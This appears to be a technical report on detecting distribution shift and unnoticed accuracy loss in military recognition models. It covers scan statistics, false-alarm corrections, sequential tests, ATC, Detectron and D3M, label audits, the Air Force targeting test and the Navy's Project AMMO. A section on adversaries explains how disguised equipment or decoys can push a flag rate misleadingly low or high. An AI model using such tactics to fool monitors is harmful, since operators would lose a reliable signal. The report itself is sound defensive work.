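Sectors are lines on a map, and an adversary may deploy a new vehicle where four of them meet. Each sector would then see a quarter of the rise, perhaps too little to set off its own alarm. A scan statistic avoids this problem by searching for clusters without regard to boundaries. It draws circles of many sizes around many points and, for each circle, looks at the past day, two days, three days and so on. Every combination of a circle and a period gets a score:

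score = c ln(c/E) + (C − c) ln((C − c)/(C − E))

C is the number of flags in the whole area and period under study, c is the number inside the circle during the chosen days, and E is the number expected there. Suppose a theater has 600 flags in a week, and one circle has 54 of them over three days when analysts expected 30. The score is 54 × ln(1.8) + 546 × ln(546/570), or about 8.3. Only circles with more flags than expected count as candidates.

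The highest score will always look impressive because it is the largest from thousands of overlapping circles. To judge it, analysts simulate the same week 999 times with no cluster in it, run the complete search each time and record the highest score. If only nine of the simulated weeks score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 1%. The simulation has to move whole flights instead of single images, because flags from the same flight are correlated.

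ESSENCE includes a scan statistic, but many of its records give only a postal code, which limits how precisely it can locate a cluster. Drone images have exact coordinates as long as satellite navigation works. The expected number of flags in an area, E, must account for the amount of flying there, because a week of heavy flying over one valley will produce more flags even if nothing in the valley has changed.

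### The cost of many tests

Suppose a fleet divides its images into 40 strata and tests each one every day, accepting a false alarm in 1% of tests. It would run 14,600 tests a year and get about 146 false alarms, with a 33% chance of at least one on any given day. Issues in Science and Technology's *Syndromic Surveillance* gives the example of every US county running a single test with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With about 3,000 counties, there would be three false alarms a day nationwide.

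The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each stratum may raise a false alarm on only 0.025% of days, and the fleet has fewer than four false alarms a year. But raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.48 standard deviations also cuts the chance of detecting a rise of three standard deviations on the day it happens from 75% to 32%.

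False-discovery control is a compromise that limits the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of the chance of any false alarm. Analysts sort the day's 40 p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 1/40 of the chosen share, the second with 2/40 and so on. They raise an alarm for the last p-value that is below its limit and for all smaller ones. With a share of 10%, the first five limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125. If the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, analysts raise alarms for four strata, whereas a Bonferroni correction with the same 10% would allow only the first.

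| Rule for 40 strata | False alarms when nothing has changed | Chance of catching one stratum's rise of three standard deviations that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in each stratum | About 146 a year | 75% |
| Bonferroni, 1% for the whole fleet | About 4 a year | 32% |
| False-discovery control at 10% | At least one on about 36 days a year | About 58%, and more if other strata rise too |

ESSENCE has a summary alert based on false-discovery control. This method suits a change that affects many sectors at once, because each small p-value loosens the threshold for the next.

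A stricter threshold reduces detection much more for some methods than for others. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* compares several algorithms on 64 small outbreaks. One that compares each day with the previous week detected 86% of the outbreaks at a false-alarm rate of about 5%, but only 11% at about 1%. Over the same change, detection by a hidden Markov model, which estimates from the whole series of counts whether an outbreak is under way, fell from 100% to 94%. Its average detection delay, adjusted for missed outbreaks, grew from 5.1 to 8.6 days.

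### Checking continuously

A correction for testing 40 strata at once does not account for repeating the tests every day. A single test at the 1% level, repeated daily for a year, has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential tests solve this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often analysts check the data.

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for robots that repeat the same task, such as a fleet of aircraft taxiing to a runway. For a drone fleet, each repetition could be one sortie. The test pairs a new sortie with a randomly chosen one from the reference period, and a small neural network predicts which of the two is newer. If nothing has changed, the network's accuracy can be no better than chance, which is 50%.

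A score M starts at 1. Each correct guess multiplies it by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. Those two factors average 1, so in unchanged conditions M has no tendency to grow, like a gambler's money in a fair game. This makes M a martingale, and by Doob's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 100 in unchanged conditions is at most 1%. The operator can therefore check M after every sortie and raise the alarm if it reaches 100.

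Thirteen correct guesses in a row are enough for M to reach 100. If the network is right 80% of the time, M needs about 26 sorties at its typical rate of growth. If it is right less than 62% of the time, M tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound, so the guarantee against false alarms does not cover missed shifts. With 40 strata, raising the threshold to 4,000 keeps the fleet-wide chance of a false alarm at 1% and lengthens the typical wait only from 26 sorties to 46.

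In a flight simulator, Luo and colleagues' test detected gradually worsening conditions up to eleven times as fast as an earlier sequential method. But the test treats any change as a shift, including the arrival of winter, so a fleet would have to draw its reference sorties from the same season or remove the seasonal pattern from the data before giving it to the network.

### False alarms in a 2026 comparison of drift detectors

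Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often five common detectors raise an alarm when nothing has changed. Each detector ran once a day for 30 simulated days on random batches from a collection of census records with 14 variables, and Singh repeated each experiment five times. These are the average numbers of days with a false alarm:

| Records per day | Population stability index | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Classifier |
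|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The population stability index sorts values into ten bins and adds up the differences between the old and new shares in each bin. Singh used the standard industry threshold of 0.2. With 50 records, chance alone gives an average index of about 9/50, or 0.18, for each variable, so some of the 14 variables will exceed 0.2 nearly every day. With 300 records, the average is 0.03. The threshold does not change with batch size, so a fleet that applied one fixed limit to busy and quiet sectors would get most of its alarms from the quiet ones.

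The classifier is trained to tell new records from old ones. Like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, it rarely raised a false alarm with 200 records, but it missed more real changes than that test did. When Singh shifted the ages in the data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected up to 90% of the shifted days and the classifier up to 46%. A fourth detector, which measures the distance between whole distributions, raised very few false alarms but detected almost no changes.

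The published false-alarm counts are identical with and without a Bonferroni correction at every batch size, so they do not support Singh's conclusion that the correction greatly reduces false alarms. Fourteen uncorrected tests at the 5% level should produce a false alarm on about half of all days if the variables are independent, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test never averaged more than 0.4 false-alarm days in 30. The software may have applied a correction in both runs. The batches were also independent random samples. Flights are not independent, so false alarms should be more common in a real fleet.

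### Alerts and delays in practice

The most favorable evaluation comes from Bio-ALIRT, a Defense Department research program whose teams included ESSENCE's developers. Siegrist and Pavlin's *Bio-ALIRT Biosurveillance Detection Algorithm Evaluation* describes a test on real military and civilian records from five US metropolitan areas. Specialists identified 15 outbreaks and withheld the test-period dates from the teams. The best algorithms found all 15 with one false alert every two weeks, often on the day the specialists had chosen as the start. That was more than 18 days, on average, before the specialists thought health officials would have recognized the outbreak.

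There are several reasons to discount this result. The specialists found the outbreaks by looking for rises in the same records, with help from a simple detection algorithm, and nobody checked whether local officials had seen an outbreak at the time. The evaluators also set each alert threshold using the quiet days of the test period, which a working system cannot do. And they applied the false-alert rate separately to two syndromes in each of five areas, so a rate of one every two weeks adds up to about five false alerts a week.

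Larger systems produce far more alerts. *What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways?* (Coletta and Zhou, 2019) reports that the CDC's civilian ESSENCE generates about that many, and that health workers frequently ignore them. Coletta and Zhou tried ranking the alerts by the size of the count, how far it exceeded the prediction, and how many related alerts had occurred recently. The 20 highest-ranked alerts included real clusters, such as health workers exposed to meningitis bacteria and children exposed to a bat at a summer camp. A fleet could rank its alarms this way, so that analysts with time for only five a day see the most persistent ones first.

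Alarms, like flags on single images, are mostly false when real events are rare. *Assessing 3 Outbreak Detection Algorithms in an Electronic Syndromic Surveillance System* reports results from naval ships and bases in Peru. At one site, the algorithms raised no alert in 97.4% of the periods without an outbreak and detected the only outbreak in three years, but only 20% of their alerts were true.

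The closest parallel to a moving fleet is the US Navy's extension of ESSENCE to its ships, described in *Development of a New Fleet Disease and Injury Surveillance Capability Using ESSENCE* (Bowman, McGee and colleagues, 2025). The methods used for bases on land did not transfer, because ships store their records differently and their crews are smaller, healthier and closed off from other people. Medical staff in four regional units instead reviewed graphs for individual ships, over 600 in all. In one case they spotted a rise in stomach illness on a large ship and found from the notes that many patients had eaten street food in port. Laboratory tests confirmed norovirus.

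Three of the Navy's difficulties would affect drones as well:

- **Late records.** Ships send their records when they have a connection. About 62% arrived within three days of the visit, 74% within a week and 90% within four weeks, and small ships were slower than large ones.
- **Small numbers.** A small ship may see only 5 to 15 patients a week.
- **Gaps.** Some ships stopped reporting for a time, apparently because of maintenance, port visits or a switch to paper records.

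Late records make the most recent days look quiet. A fleet's analysts can avoid part of this problem by using the flag rate among images whose entries have arrived, instead of the number of flags. But drones in areas where the adversary jams radio links will report last, and those are the areas where something new is most likely, so the missing entries are not a random sample. Analysts should recalculate each day's rate as more entries arrive, and report how many are still missing.

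A rise is hard to detect when counts are small. Suppose a unit expects two flags a week and the true average doubles to four. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a weekly test that keeps false alarms below 1% requires at least seven flags, and the unit would reach seven in only 11% of weeks. Cumulative sums help, as does combining the unit's counts with those of similar units.

A gap in the data can cause false alarms after it ends. If a clinic's missing days enter the baseline as zeros, the prediction falls and normal counts look high when the data return. To prevent this, ESSENCE treats a run of M zeros as missing data when pᴹ is below 1%, where p is the share of the other baseline days that are zero. That takes three zeros in a row for a clinic with zeros on 10% of ordinary days, and seven for one with zeros on half its days. A fleet doesn't need this rule if its log includes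 unflagged images, because then only a gap leaves the log empty.

### How a moving baseline absorbs a slow drift

A baseline that follows the seasons will also follow any other gradual change. Suppose a fleet's flag rate starts at 6% and rises by 0.02 percentage points a day because the adversary is slowly replacing old vehicles with new ones. After a year it is 13.3%. The fleet compares each day with the average of a 28-day baseline that ended two days earlier, as in ESSENCE. The middle of that baseline is 16.5 days in the past, so once the baseline is full, the current rate stays only 0.33 percentage points above the average throughout the year.

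If the rate normally varies by one point from day to day, an excess of 0.33 points is a third of a standard deviation. A daily test at the 1% level would raise an alarm on about eight days in the year instead of about four, a difference too small to notice. A cumulative sum with k = 0.5 does no better, because the average excess is smaller than the allowance and does not build up. A regression with a trend term, like the one in ESSENCE, would hide even this excess, because it fits the slope and predicts that the rise will continue.

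When ESSENCE fits the regression, it guards against sudden jumps by replacing extreme baseline values with the limits of the normal range. This does not stop a slow drift from shifting the baseline, because almost every day's value is within that range.

A fixed baseline does catch the rise. If the fleet compares each day's flag rate with the original 6%, adjusted for season and mission, the excess passes half a standard deviation after 25 days. The cumulative sum then starts to grow and reaches 4 at about day 45, when the flag rate is only 6.9%. Chance variation would move that date somewhat, usually earlier.

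A fixed baseline can go out of date, which is why ESSENCE's developers avoided long histories. Sensors age and procedures change, so after a year or two the baseline may no longer describe the current fleet. Analysts can run both a moving and a fixed baseline on the same log, using the moving one to catch sudden changes and the fixed one to catch slow ones. They should replace the fixed baseline only deliberately, after checking the model's accuracy on labeled recent images.

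## When accuracy falls but flags do not rise: an Air Force target-recognition test

Even a perfect baseline doesn't help if a model can fail without producing more flags. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test in which an experimental target-recognition program seems to have failed this way. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first used a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile from an angle. When it received data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," said Simpson, who blamed the training data.

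Simpson's remarks seem to be the only public source for these figures. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) summarized the Defense One article on December 13. A later retelling in Air Force Times places the failure "in real conditions", but Defense One describes only a test with data from a different sensor. Neither outlet gives the number of images or the model's accuracy at the familiar angle. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so any of them could have caused the failure. The test is also five years old, so it doesn't show how well current recognizers perform.

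### Why the flag rate would have stayed low

A confidence-based detector measures the model's confidence, not its accuracy. Simpson's 90% could mean that the model was confident on 90% of the images, in which case a detector would have flagged the other 10%. Since 75 of every 100 answers were wrong, at least 65 of every 100 would have been wrong and unflagged.

The 90% could also be the model's average confidence. In that case, a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 could have flagged at most 20 images in 100, because more scores that low would have pulled the average below 90%. The model would still have misidentified at least 55 images in 100 without the detector flagging them. A higher cut-off might have caught more of these errors, but any rise in the flag rate would depend on the model's confidence at the familiar angle. If that confidence was also around 90%, the flag rate would probably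 have changed little.

### Whether newer models still fail this way

Shaya (2026) found a similar loss of accuracy in a November 2026 experiment with radar images, reported in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* Shaya trained a modern network on 40 types of civilian vehicle and tested it at radar angles missing from its training data. When the training data covered only one angle, accuracy at that angle was 83% to 89%. At the missing angles, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

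Shaya then gave the network training images at the test angle for 30 of the 40 types. With a 45-degree gap, accuracy on the other ten types was 9%, down from 22% when no type had training images at that angle. The network assigned 89.5% of the images of those ten types to one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. It had apparently learned to associate the angle with those 30 types. It still recognized the 30 types 69% of the time, so a user might have thought it worked well at that angle.

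Shaya concludes that gaps in the training data produce confident misidentifications. The published results include the vehicle the network named but not its confidence, so they do not establish that the misidentifications were confident. The proposed remedy compares each image's angle with the nearest training angle for each candidate vehicle and sends the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This rule needs only information that the sensor already records, and it would have flagged the near-vertical missile images regardless of the model's confidence.

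Recent evidence also shows that detectors themselves can fail. In tests in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, changed conditions lowered the AUROC of some detectors to about 50%, no better than guessing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) explains that engineers design models to give the same answer when an object's lighting or position changes, so a detector that relies on those answers has little to react to. A change can also remove details the model needs while its confidence stays high, as *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out for medical images.

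A detector that measures distance from the training data might have caught the Air Force failure. One such detector, from Rainey and colleagues, flagged most real radar pictures taken from a much higher angle. But its flag rate was a poor guide to the model's accuracy. The version of the model with the most flags, on 96% of those pictures, was also the most accurate, at 81%, while the version with 88% flagged was right only 26% of the time. These percentages are rough because the set had only 114 pictures of two types of vehicle.

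### Four combinations of flags and accuracy

| | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Flags stay flat** | Ordinary operation | The Air Force test, if confidence was as high at the familiar angle |
| **Flags rise** | Harmless shift, as with the noise-free simulated radar pictures | Harmful shift that the detector notices, as with the higher-angle radar pictures |

When accuracy falls but flags do not rise, nothing prompts anyone to look for a problem. This is more dangerous than a rise in flags while accuracy holds steady, which wastes analysts' time.

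Unflagged errors are common even when the flag rate rises. Rainey and colleagues counted correct answers separately for flagged and unflagged pictures in a set of real radar pictures taken from angles similar to those in the training data. Their counts imply that the detector did not flag between 44% and 77% of the pictures the model got wrong, depending on the version of the model.

In some cases the problem is impossible to detect from the images, because they have not changed. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes an example in which the inputs stay the same but the correct labels change at random. A military equivalent would be an adversary who starts carrying missiles in ordinary covered trucks. The images would look the same, but the label "civilian truck" would sometimes be wrong.

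### Estimating the error rate from confidence scores

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method that estimates the error rate from a flag rate. It starts with labeled reference images that the model did not train on. Suppose the model gets 80 of 1,000 such images wrong. Analysts then set a confidence threshold so that exactly 80 of the 1,000 images fall below it. If the threshold is 0.62 and 150 of the next 1,000 field images fall below it, the estimated error rate is 15%.

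The number of low-scoring images only needs to match the number of images the model gets wrong; they do not have to be the same images. A fleet that logs confidence scores could calculate the estimate every day without new labels.

Garg and colleagues compared the estimates with the true accuracy on many collections. The table shows the average differences, in percentage points, for one type of network. The last column is for a simpler method that estimates accuracy as the model's average confidence.

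| Test images | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs from newer collections | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Satellite images | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Animals, same kinds as in training | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| Animals, new kinds within known categories | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| Objects, same kinds as in training | 10.3 | 16.1 |
| Objects, new kinds within known categories | 18.3 | 29.9 |

The method did best when familiar objects appeared under somewhat different conditions. It did much worse with new types within a known category, which is what a fleet faces when an adversary introduces a new type of tank.

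More recent work has reduced some errors of this sort. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports tests of how well several methods estimate sensitivity and precision, which measure performance on particular classes. On one set of altered photographs, ATC's average error was 17.1 points with ordinary confidence scores and 8.5 points with scores adjusted separately for each class.

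No adjustment can make the method reliable for every shift. Garg and colleagues proved that analysts can determine a model's accuracy from unlabeled images only if they make some assumption about how the world has changed. Suppose 10% of a fleet's images show covered vehicles, of which four in five are trucks and the rest are missile launchers. The model calls them all trucks, so it mislabels the launchers, which are 2% of all images. The share of covered vehicles then rises to 20%. If rain has made more drivers cover their loads, the mix is probably the same and the error rate on all images from covered vehicles rises to 4%. If all the additional covered vehicles are launchers, that rate rises to 12%. The images and the scores could be identical in both cases, so ATC would give the same estimate.

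The Air Force test shows how far off ATC's estimate could be. If the recognizer had been right 90% of the time at the familiar angle, ATC would have set its confidence threshold so that 10% of those images fell below it. With the same spread of confidence at the new angle, the estimated error rate would have stayed at 10% while the true rate was 75%.

### Detecting harmful shift through disagreement

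Another approach is to check whether other models that fit the training data equally well would give different answers in the field. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces a test called Detectron based on this idea. It trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the training data and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new images. Agreement on a single training image counts for more than disagreement on all the new images together, so the classifiers cannot give up accuracy on the training data in order to disagree. If they still disagree far more on the new images than on unseen images from the same distribution as the training data, the training data do not determine the right answers for the new images, and the shift may be harmful.

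Training new classifiers for every batch is slow and requires access to the training data. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version called D3M. Its last layer produces a range of possible scores for each image instead of a single set. D3M uses these scores to draw 5,000 random sets of answers for a batch, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's normal answers. Before deployment, engineers repeat this for 1,000 batches of familiar data. In the field, D3M raises an alarm if a batch's highest rate exceeds that of all but a chosen share of the familiar batches, such as 5%.

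Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three collections in which models were known to lose accuracy. With the permitted false-alarm rate set at 10%, it detected these shares of the shifted batches:

| Cases in batch | Heart disease records | Everyday photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

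The more important test used records of over 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. A model that predicted deaths within 14 days lost little accuracy over later years, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than other methods did. Another model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, did much worse as the researchers added patients over 85, and D3M detected that decline about as well as the best alternatives. D3M therefore distinguished a harmless shift from a harmful one, at least in this hospital system.

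The detection rates are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10%. They also chose the settings for each experiment partly by how well D3M detected the shift being tested, which a fleet cannot do for a shift it has not yet encountered.

The mathematical guarantees also apply only to an idealized version of D3M with two possible answers and independent samples. They assume that the correct answer for a given input doesn't change, so they don't cover the missiles in covered trucks. A rise in disagreement is certain to mean lower accuracy only if it is at least 2(κ + ε), where κ limits how far the new inputs differ from the old ones and ε is the model's original error rate. With κ at 0.2 and ε at 0.05, disagreement would have to rise by 50 percentage points. If the original model is poorly trained, the alternative models may disagree as much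 on familiar data as on new data, and D3M may then detect a harmful shift hardly more often than it raises false alarms.

D3M would probably also have missed the Air Force failure. In three of the four experiments, the researchers used a setting at which a random answer differs from the model's normal one with probability equal to one minus the model's confidence. If the model is 90% confident on each of 200 images, a typical set of random answers differs on 10% of them, and the set that differs most out of 5,000 differs on about 18%. These numbers are the same whether the model is right or wrong. At 80% confidence, the highest rate would be about 30%, so D3M reacts to falling confidence much as a flag rate does.

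Detectron has a better chance in such cases because it searches for classifiers that disagree with the deployed model, even where that model is confident. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, it detected 83% of shifted batches of 50 everyday photographs, compared with D3M's 74%. A fleet could run it on a central server, using the images that its drones upload. Neither method appears to have a published test on military images.

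### What an adversary can do to the signal

Simpson said the Air Force result was a reminder of how vulnerable AI is to false data. Three months earlier, Defense One's *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force's Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had reported a similar concern among experts that more data on the battlefield gives an enemy more to attack. An adversary can make a flag rate misleadingly high or low.

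One way is to make new equipment look familiar, which lowers the hit rate in the flag-rate formula. In the earlier fleet, suppose new vehicles replace familiar ones in 8% of all images, and the detector flags them only as often as familiar ones. The flag rate stays at 6.1%, although the share of novel images has risen from 2% to 10%. Familiar surroundings may also help hide new equipment. When Shaya removed the vehicles from the radar images, the network still named 63% of the vehicles correctly, which shows how much a model can rely on the background.

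The opposite tactic is to provoke flags with decoys or odd markings. If decoys make up 10% of the images and the detector flags all of them, the flag rate rises from 6.1% to about 15.5%. In a week of 10,000 images, analysts then have about 1,550 flags to check instead of 610. They may respond by raising the threshold, which would also hide some of the real new equipment.

A high flag rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show whether the adversary has new equipment or is only pretending to.

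### Checking a random sample of unflagged images

The main remedy is to have people label a random sample of the images that the detector did not flag. An adversary cannot easily manipulate this check, because nobody knows in advance which images it will include.

If the error rate among unflagged images is p, the probability of finding no errors in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 images, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if analysts check 300 images and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, the limit is about 3/n. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

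Large failures take far fewer labels to find. If the Air Force model was confident on 90% of the images, at least 65 of every 90 unflagged answers were wrong. The probability that five randomly chosen unflagged answers would all have been correct is less than 0.2%, so an analyst could have discovered the problem in a few minutes by labeling five images.

Checking only flagged images cannot replace this. The overall error rate is

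e = r × e₁ + (1 − r) × e₀

where r is the flag rate, e₁ is the error rate among flagged images and e₀ is the error rate among unflagged ones. Suppose the detector flags 10% of images and analysts find that the model got 40% of those wrong. This contributes 4 percentage points to the overall error rate. If 1% of the unflagged answers are wrong, the total is 4.9%, and if 70% are wrong, it is 67%. Analysts who look only at flags would see the same thing in both cases, even if they checked every flag.

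The 300 images must be close to independent. If analysts take ten frames from each of 30 sorties, and errors within a sortie have a correlation of 0.2, the sample is equivalent to about 107 independent images. Finding no errors would then put the limit near 2.8% instead of 1%. Taking one frame from each of 300 sorties would be much better.

A fleet-wide sample can also provide little information about any one place. With 20 equally busy sectors, 300 images give about 15 per sector, and finding no errors in 15 images shows only that the sector's error rate is probably below 18%. Analysts should therefore take extra images from sectors where conditions have changed or where an error would do the most harm, and weight the results by each sector's share of all the fleet's images when calculating the fleet-wide rate.

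The labels must also be more reliable than the model. Analysts should judge each image before they see the model's answer, and use another sensor or a later report when they cannot tell what the image shows from the image alone. At Nazar's default upload rate of 1%, a fleet that processes 10,000 images a week would yield about 94 unflagged ones, so a sample of 300 would take just over three weeks to collect.

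If an audit finds many errors, the fleet has to decide whether to retrain the model. Retraining takes many more labels than measuring accuracy does, and *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* warns that a model retrained from scratch on a few new labels may learn the random errors in those labels. But even a small audit can show a commander that units should stop relying on the model's answers in the meantime.

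## From monitoring to retraining: the US Navy's Project AMMO

Project AMMO gives the US Navy software to monitor the recognition models on its underwater drones, retrain them when they no longer work well in the field, and install the new versions. The drones search for mines with side-scan sonar, which sends out sound to both sides and builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes. The model then marks shapes that may be mines.

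Mine-recognition models, like Maven's, have trouble with new surroundings. In remarks reproduced by the contractor Latent AI, Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, said that the floor of the Red Sea looks different from the floor off Hawaii. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, explains that engineers designed existing systems for uniform seabeds with little marine life. In busier coastal waters, the systems confuse targets with clutter.

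The DIU gave prototype agreements to five companies in 2022, and each had deployed its part of the system by April 2024, according to Verdict (2024). ExecutiveBiz lists the companies as Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases.

### One retraining cycle

The Navy has not published its procedure in detail, but the general steps are known. Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO* lists what the Pentagon needed: monitoring after deployment, an efficient way to get data off the vehicles, rapid retraining, and conversion of each model to suit the vehicle's hardware. Chen, Dorn and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Retraining Architecture for Deploying AI/ML at the Speed of Relevance*, describe a similar system at the drone manufacturer General Atomics and give more detail on the middle steps. Together, the two accounts suggest a cycle like this:

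1. **Mission.** The drone searches an area, runs the model on its sonar images, and stores the images and the model's answers.
2. **Recovery.** The crew brings the drone back and copies its data to a central store.
3. **Review.** Analysts pick out the useful parts. At General Atomics, they could reduce a four-hour flight recording to the important ten-second events.
4. **Labeling.** People mark what each image shows, while software adds details such as how much of the target is hidden.
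5. **Retraining.** Engineers train several versions with different settings and selections of data, then register the best one along with a record of how they made it.
6. **Testing.** Engineers try the new model on images that they kept out of training, from both old and new conditions.
7. **Reinstallation.** They convert the model to run on the drone's processor and load it before the next mission.

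Chen and colleagues report that automation cut the time to run their pipeline by 75% and that accuracy rose by 10% in one use case. People still had to review and label the images.

The Navy went through such a cycle in a fall 2023 exercise. Commander Eli Ford, a Navy program manager, described it in a statement reproduced in Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*. Teams collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned the updated models to the operators.

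### From six months to a few days

Verdict credits the DIU with finding that a model update now takes a few days instead of six months. Neither the DIU nor the Navy appears to have published the measurements behind this finding. The contractors' figures differ. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* implies a drop from six months to about five days. In a June 2024 announcement, Domino Data Lab (2024) said only that retraining had gone from months to weeks. Its later customer page says that the time to deploy a model fell from six months to six days, and the time to retrain one against more threats fell from 12 months to six days.

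It is therefore unclear when the measured period begins and ends. A commander needs to know how long it takes from the first appearance of a new mine until the drones can recognize it. Suppose the drones need 7 days to return with images of the mine, analysts need 14 days to collect and label enough of them, testing takes 10 days, and the drones wait another 7 days for the updated model to be installed. If the six-month figure covers none of these stages, cutting it to six days shortens the whole response from 218 days to 44, a reduction of 80% rather than 97%. Further improvements would have to come mostly from the other stages.

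The figure also does not measure accuracy. A fast update can produce a worse model, and no public account gives the hit rates or false alarms of AMMO's models before and after retraining. Mine recognition is so difficult that a separate Defense Innovation Unit call for drones to find seabed mines asked for a probability of correct classification of preferably at least 60%, and a false-alarm probability of up to 40%. Campbell said the project had helped to halve the time needed to search the ocean floor, according to gCaptain. This is closer to what the Navy wants from its drones, but a faster search does not necessarily find more mines.

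### AMMO in 2026

The project has moved from prototype to a much larger contract. NIWC Pacific, a Navy technology center, announced in *Notice of intent to sole source award to Domino Data Lab Inc* (2024) that it would pay Domino to install the AMMO tools in government cloud systems. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that another award would extend the work beyond mines. In late April 2026, the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million, according to Stone's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (2026). By then the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz.

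Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Reuters that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in a week instead of a year. His example was hypothetical, his company has a contract to promote, and a Navy spokesman was not immediately able to comment. No public report appears to show how quickly the Navy has updated a model during the mine clearance, or how well an updated model worked.

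### The drift monitors

Two of the five companies supplied monitoring tools. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) credits Fiddler with a "vector monitoring" tool that detects drift in data such as images. The DIU's *Arize Ai — AMMO* describes Arize software that groups data into clusters so that developers can find new targets faster.

The DIU does not explain the calculations, but a common method is to cluster images by the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the model computes from them. Suppose 60% of the reference images fall into a cluster of sandy seabeds, 30% into one of rocky seabeds and 10% into one of seabeds with heavy plant growth. In the latest missions, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The population stability index adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over the clusters, which gives 0.30. This is above the common threshold of 0.2, so the monitor would report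 drift. Analysts can then look at images from the cluster that has grown to see what has changed.

Such a monitor can report drift without flagging any single image. The DIU's descriptions give no flag rate and no threshold at which the Navy retrains a model, and there is no public evidence that a rise in flags has ever triggered retraining in AMMO. The plan for the 2023 exercise seems to have included data collection and retraining. According to Stone, the software lets the Navy monitor how models perform in the field and identify failures, but people may still decide case by case how to respond.

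### When the units in the hardest conditions do not report

Radio waves travel only a short distance through seawater, so an underwater drone usually delivers its full log after recovery. Ford said the Navy had realized it needed to update the drones when they came back, based on what they had just learned.

The Navy does not recover every drone. In September 2026, Iran said it had captured a US underwater drone at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz (Ali and Brock, 2026, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*). The Pentagon said the drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier. The Navy could not retrieve any log still on board, although a log from a drone that failed in contested waters would have been especially useful.

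Missing logs can make the observed flag rate fall while conditions get worse. For example, suppose 15 drones search sandy seabeds and five search a cluttered coast, and each processes 1,000 images a week. In the first week, every drone reports, and the detector flags 5% of the sandy images and 20% of the coastal ones, so the pooled flag rate is 8.75%. In the second week, the rates rise to 6% and 40%, and the true pooled rate is 14.5%. But the five coastal drones are late, so the observed rate is only 6%. Two weeks later, three of them have returned and the other two are lost.

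| | Drones reporting | Flag rate in the log | Lowest possible true rate | Highest possible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week | 20 of 20 | 8.75% | 8.75% | 8.75% |
| This week, first count | 15 of 20 | 6.0% | 4.5% | 29.5% |
| This week, two weeks later | 18 of 20 | 11.7% | 10.5% | 20.5% |

In the first count, the rate falls by nearly a third. The last two columns give the lowest and highest possible rates, which assume the detector flagged none or all of the missing drones' images. For the first count, that range is so wide that analysts cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell. Two weeks later, even the lowest possible rate is above last week's, so they know that flags have become more common without assuming anything about the two lost drones.

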